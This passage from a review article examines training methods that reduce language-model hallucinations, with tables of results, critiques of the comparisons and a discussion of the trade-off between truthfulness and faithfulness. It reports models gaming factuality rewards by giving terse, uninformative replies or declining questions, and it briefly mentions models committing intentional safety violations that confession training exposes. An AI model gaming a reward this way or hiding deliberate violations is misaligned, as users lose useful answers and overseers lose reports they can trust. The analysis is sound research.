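*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder reward. An answer earns 1 if a checking model finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of web documents, and 0 otherwise. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time, so this reward by itself also favours short answers. To counter this, training includes a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies.

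The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on everyday requests from real conversations with chatbots, then tested them on long texts and short questions. These results are for the model with 8 billion weights. The scores are the percentage of false claims for long texts and the percentage of wrong answers for short questions. The AlpacaEval score again comes from an automated judge.

| Training | Long texts, false | Short questions, wrong | AlpacaEval |
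|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on accurate texts | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Reward for share of true claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

This is the best evidence here that one kind of training can carry over to several tasks. The questions differed from the training data in subject and form, and a different model graded the final long texts. The smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion weights, improved by similar amounts.

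The model gave fewer wrong answers to short questions for a different reason. An answer of "I don't know" earns full marks because it contradicts nothing. On PopQA, the trained model declined 55.2% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers from about 20.4% to 18.0%. When the researchers told it to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. It had learned few, if any, new facts, but it had become much better at declining questions it would have got wrong. If it had declined the same number at random, right answers would have fallen by about ten percentage points instead of two.

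The abstract describes these results as 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Those figures are percentage-point drops. In relative terms, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

Two features of the comparison favour the all-or-nothing reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when the score on any of their tests of general ability fell by more than 10%, so the same tests are poor evidence that training preserved those abilities. They also don't mention, in describing the other reward, the terms for detail and relevance that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used. A model trained with those terms might not have lost 12 points on AlpacaEval.

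Other designs change what the reward covers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards both a correct final answer and each sentence of reasoning that the evidence supports. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for readability and format, and a penalty for length. The penalty is meant to prevent padding, but it could also encourage the model to leave things out.

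### Rewards from inside the model

Fact-checking thousands of answers is slow, so *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes the reward from a model's internal activity. Small classifiers called probes use this activity to estimate whether a retraction or correction was justified. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and staying on topic. The trained model learned to correct claims when it could give the right answer and to retract them when it couldn't.

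Most of the benefit came from these repairs. The paper attributes 10% of the reduction in hallucinations to the model making fewer of them in the first place, 35% to having the corrections in the text as the model continued writing, and 13% to the corrections themselves. These add up to 58%, so they are probably percentages of the original hallucinations, not of the total reduction. If so, training by itself prevented about one hallucination in ten.

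The method also depends on the probe working outside the data used to build it. Classifiers based on hallucination-linked neurons often did badly when the task changed. If the probe has the same weakness, its reward would encourage the wrong claims on an unfamiliar task.

### Fewer claims or better ones?

The studies that counted claims let us check whether the models became more accurate by writing less. This table gives the average number of claims per text before and after training. For the clinical reports, it counts medical terms instead of claims, separating those that appear in the doctor's conversation from those that don't.

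| Study and test | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 2 biographies | 12.2 / 17.1 | 5.2 / 2.0 |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 2 medical answers | 11.8 / 12.5 | 6.8 / 3.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 3 on open-ended topics, DPO | 27.0 / 29.2 | 12.0 / 10.8 |
| Jones and colleagues, Orca clinical reports | 17.2 / 16.9 | 9.9 / 8.0 |
| Jones and colleagues, Vicuna clinical reports | 17.6 / 15.0 | 9.4 / 6.3 |
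| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3 8B biographies | 8.8 / 8.6 | 21.2 / 5.0 |

Tian and colleagues' models became more informative about people they hadn't trained on, so they must already have had facts they weren't stating. Qwen3's biographies lost more than half their claims, but nearly all the lost claims were false, partly because the original model made more than two false claims for every true one. The loss of useful information was clearer for Vicuna, whose reports lost 15% of the details that the conversation supported. In a clinical report, a missing allergy may be worse than an unsupported adjective, but none of these counts is weighted by importance.

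The evidence on model size is limited. Tian and colleagues used only models with 7 billion weights, and the largest models in this table have 13 billion. The all-or-nothing reward worked at 4 and 8 billion weights, but those results give little indication of how it would work at several hundred billion. A larger model holds more facts, so it has fewer errors to remove, but the remaining errors may be harder to recognise.

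### Owning up to mistakes

Training in one kind of honesty might also carry over to another. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess, or report their own misbehaviour after giving an answer. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations.

Their explanation for the failure is that a model that breaks a rule on purpose has the information it needs to confess, but a model that gives a wrong birthday may have nothing inside it that marks the date as wrong. On this view, stronger training would not help much.

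Missing information could plausibly explain why confession training didn't expose confident errors, but it can't explain all hallucinations. Confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so a model should be able to flag some of its doubtful answers. If confession training didn't bring out even those, part of the cause may be that it rewarded a different task. The biography experiments show how easily training on one task can fail to carry over to another. Training directly on factual mistakes and then testing on new subjects would show how much of the failure comes from missing information.

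### When truth and faithfulness conflict

Rewarding a model for truth can also conflict with faithfulness to a supplied text, most obviously when the text contains a mistake. Of these groups, only Jones and colleagues report how their training affected faithfulness.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANCET*, argue that improving either factuality or faithfulness often worsens the other. Their main example is TruthX, which edits a model's internal activity while it answers. In Llama 2 7B, TruthX raised the main score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.6 to 63.6, but lowered a faithfulness score from 17.4 to 5.8. TruthX doesn't train the model's weights, so this result isn't direct evidence about the effects of training.

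The same comparison does include fine-tuned models, however, which the researchers used as a reference:

| Model and method | Truthfulness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 57.6 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuned for truthfulness | 62.5 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuned for faithfulness | 46.1 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, original | 59.5 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuned for truthfulness | 64.3 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned for faithfulness | 46.8 | 20.1 |

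In both models, training on either test improved performance on that test and worsened it on the other. A developer who trains for factual accuracy has good reason to check faithfulness too.

Whether truth and faithfulness themselves conflict is less clear. The faithfulness test, PDTB, covers how parts of a text relate, such as whether one sentence gives the reason for another. It doesn't check summaries for unsupported claims. Its overall score is the product of three others, for accuracy, resistance to misleading alternatives and consistency, so a fall in any one lowers the total. In DeepSeek, fine-tuning for truthfulness cut the accuracy score from 21.2% to 5.0% and left the other two nearly unchanged. Ordinary forgetting after training on one narrow set of questions could cause that drop.

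Truthfulness and faithfulness can improve together. ITI, an older method of editing a model's internal activity, raised DeepSeek's truthfulness from 59.5 to 62.9 and its faithfulness from 15.1 to 15.7. Wang and colleagues report that their method, which weakens selected neurons and the pathways between them, improved both scores in both models. But they chose the neurons partly by excluding those that matter for PDTB, so the method's good result on that test is not independent evidence.

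### What released models can show

Developers often publish a hallucination rate in a new model's system card. The useful figures for stored knowledge come from closed-book tests, in which the model has no search tool or supplied documents. Even these error rates mean little without the model's refusal rate.

Yona and colleagues plotted results of this kind from SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 revision of SimpleQA, with accuracy on all questions on one axis and accuracy on attempted questions on the other. A model that never declines has the same score on both, so it lies on the diagonal. Most of the leading models lay close to it. The models with fewer errors per attempted answer lay further away because they declined a large share of questions, and they gave fewer right answers overall. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. The plot doesn't cover models released in 2026, whose results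 may differ.

They also argue that most past progress on such questions came from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. If that's right, a new model's lower error rate may be due mainly to its size or its pretraining text.

Outsiders usually can't tell. Between two releases a developer may change the pretraining data, the fine-tuning examples, the reward and the default instructions. Only an ablation, in which the developer trains another version with one of these changes left out, can show what that change contributed. Suppose a company changes both its pretraining data and its reward, and publishes only the first and last of these four rates of wrong answers:

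| Pretraining data | Reward | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 55% |
| Old | New | 35% |
| New | Old | 45% |
| New | New | 30% |

The published figure falls by 25 points, from 55% to 30%. The new reward accounts for 15 of those points if the company measures its effect on the new pretraining data, or 20 if it measures the effect on the old data. The effects of the two changes overlap, perhaps because the new data taught the model to answer some of the questions that the reward taught it to decline. Someone who saw only the two published figures could not tell whether the reward had any effect.
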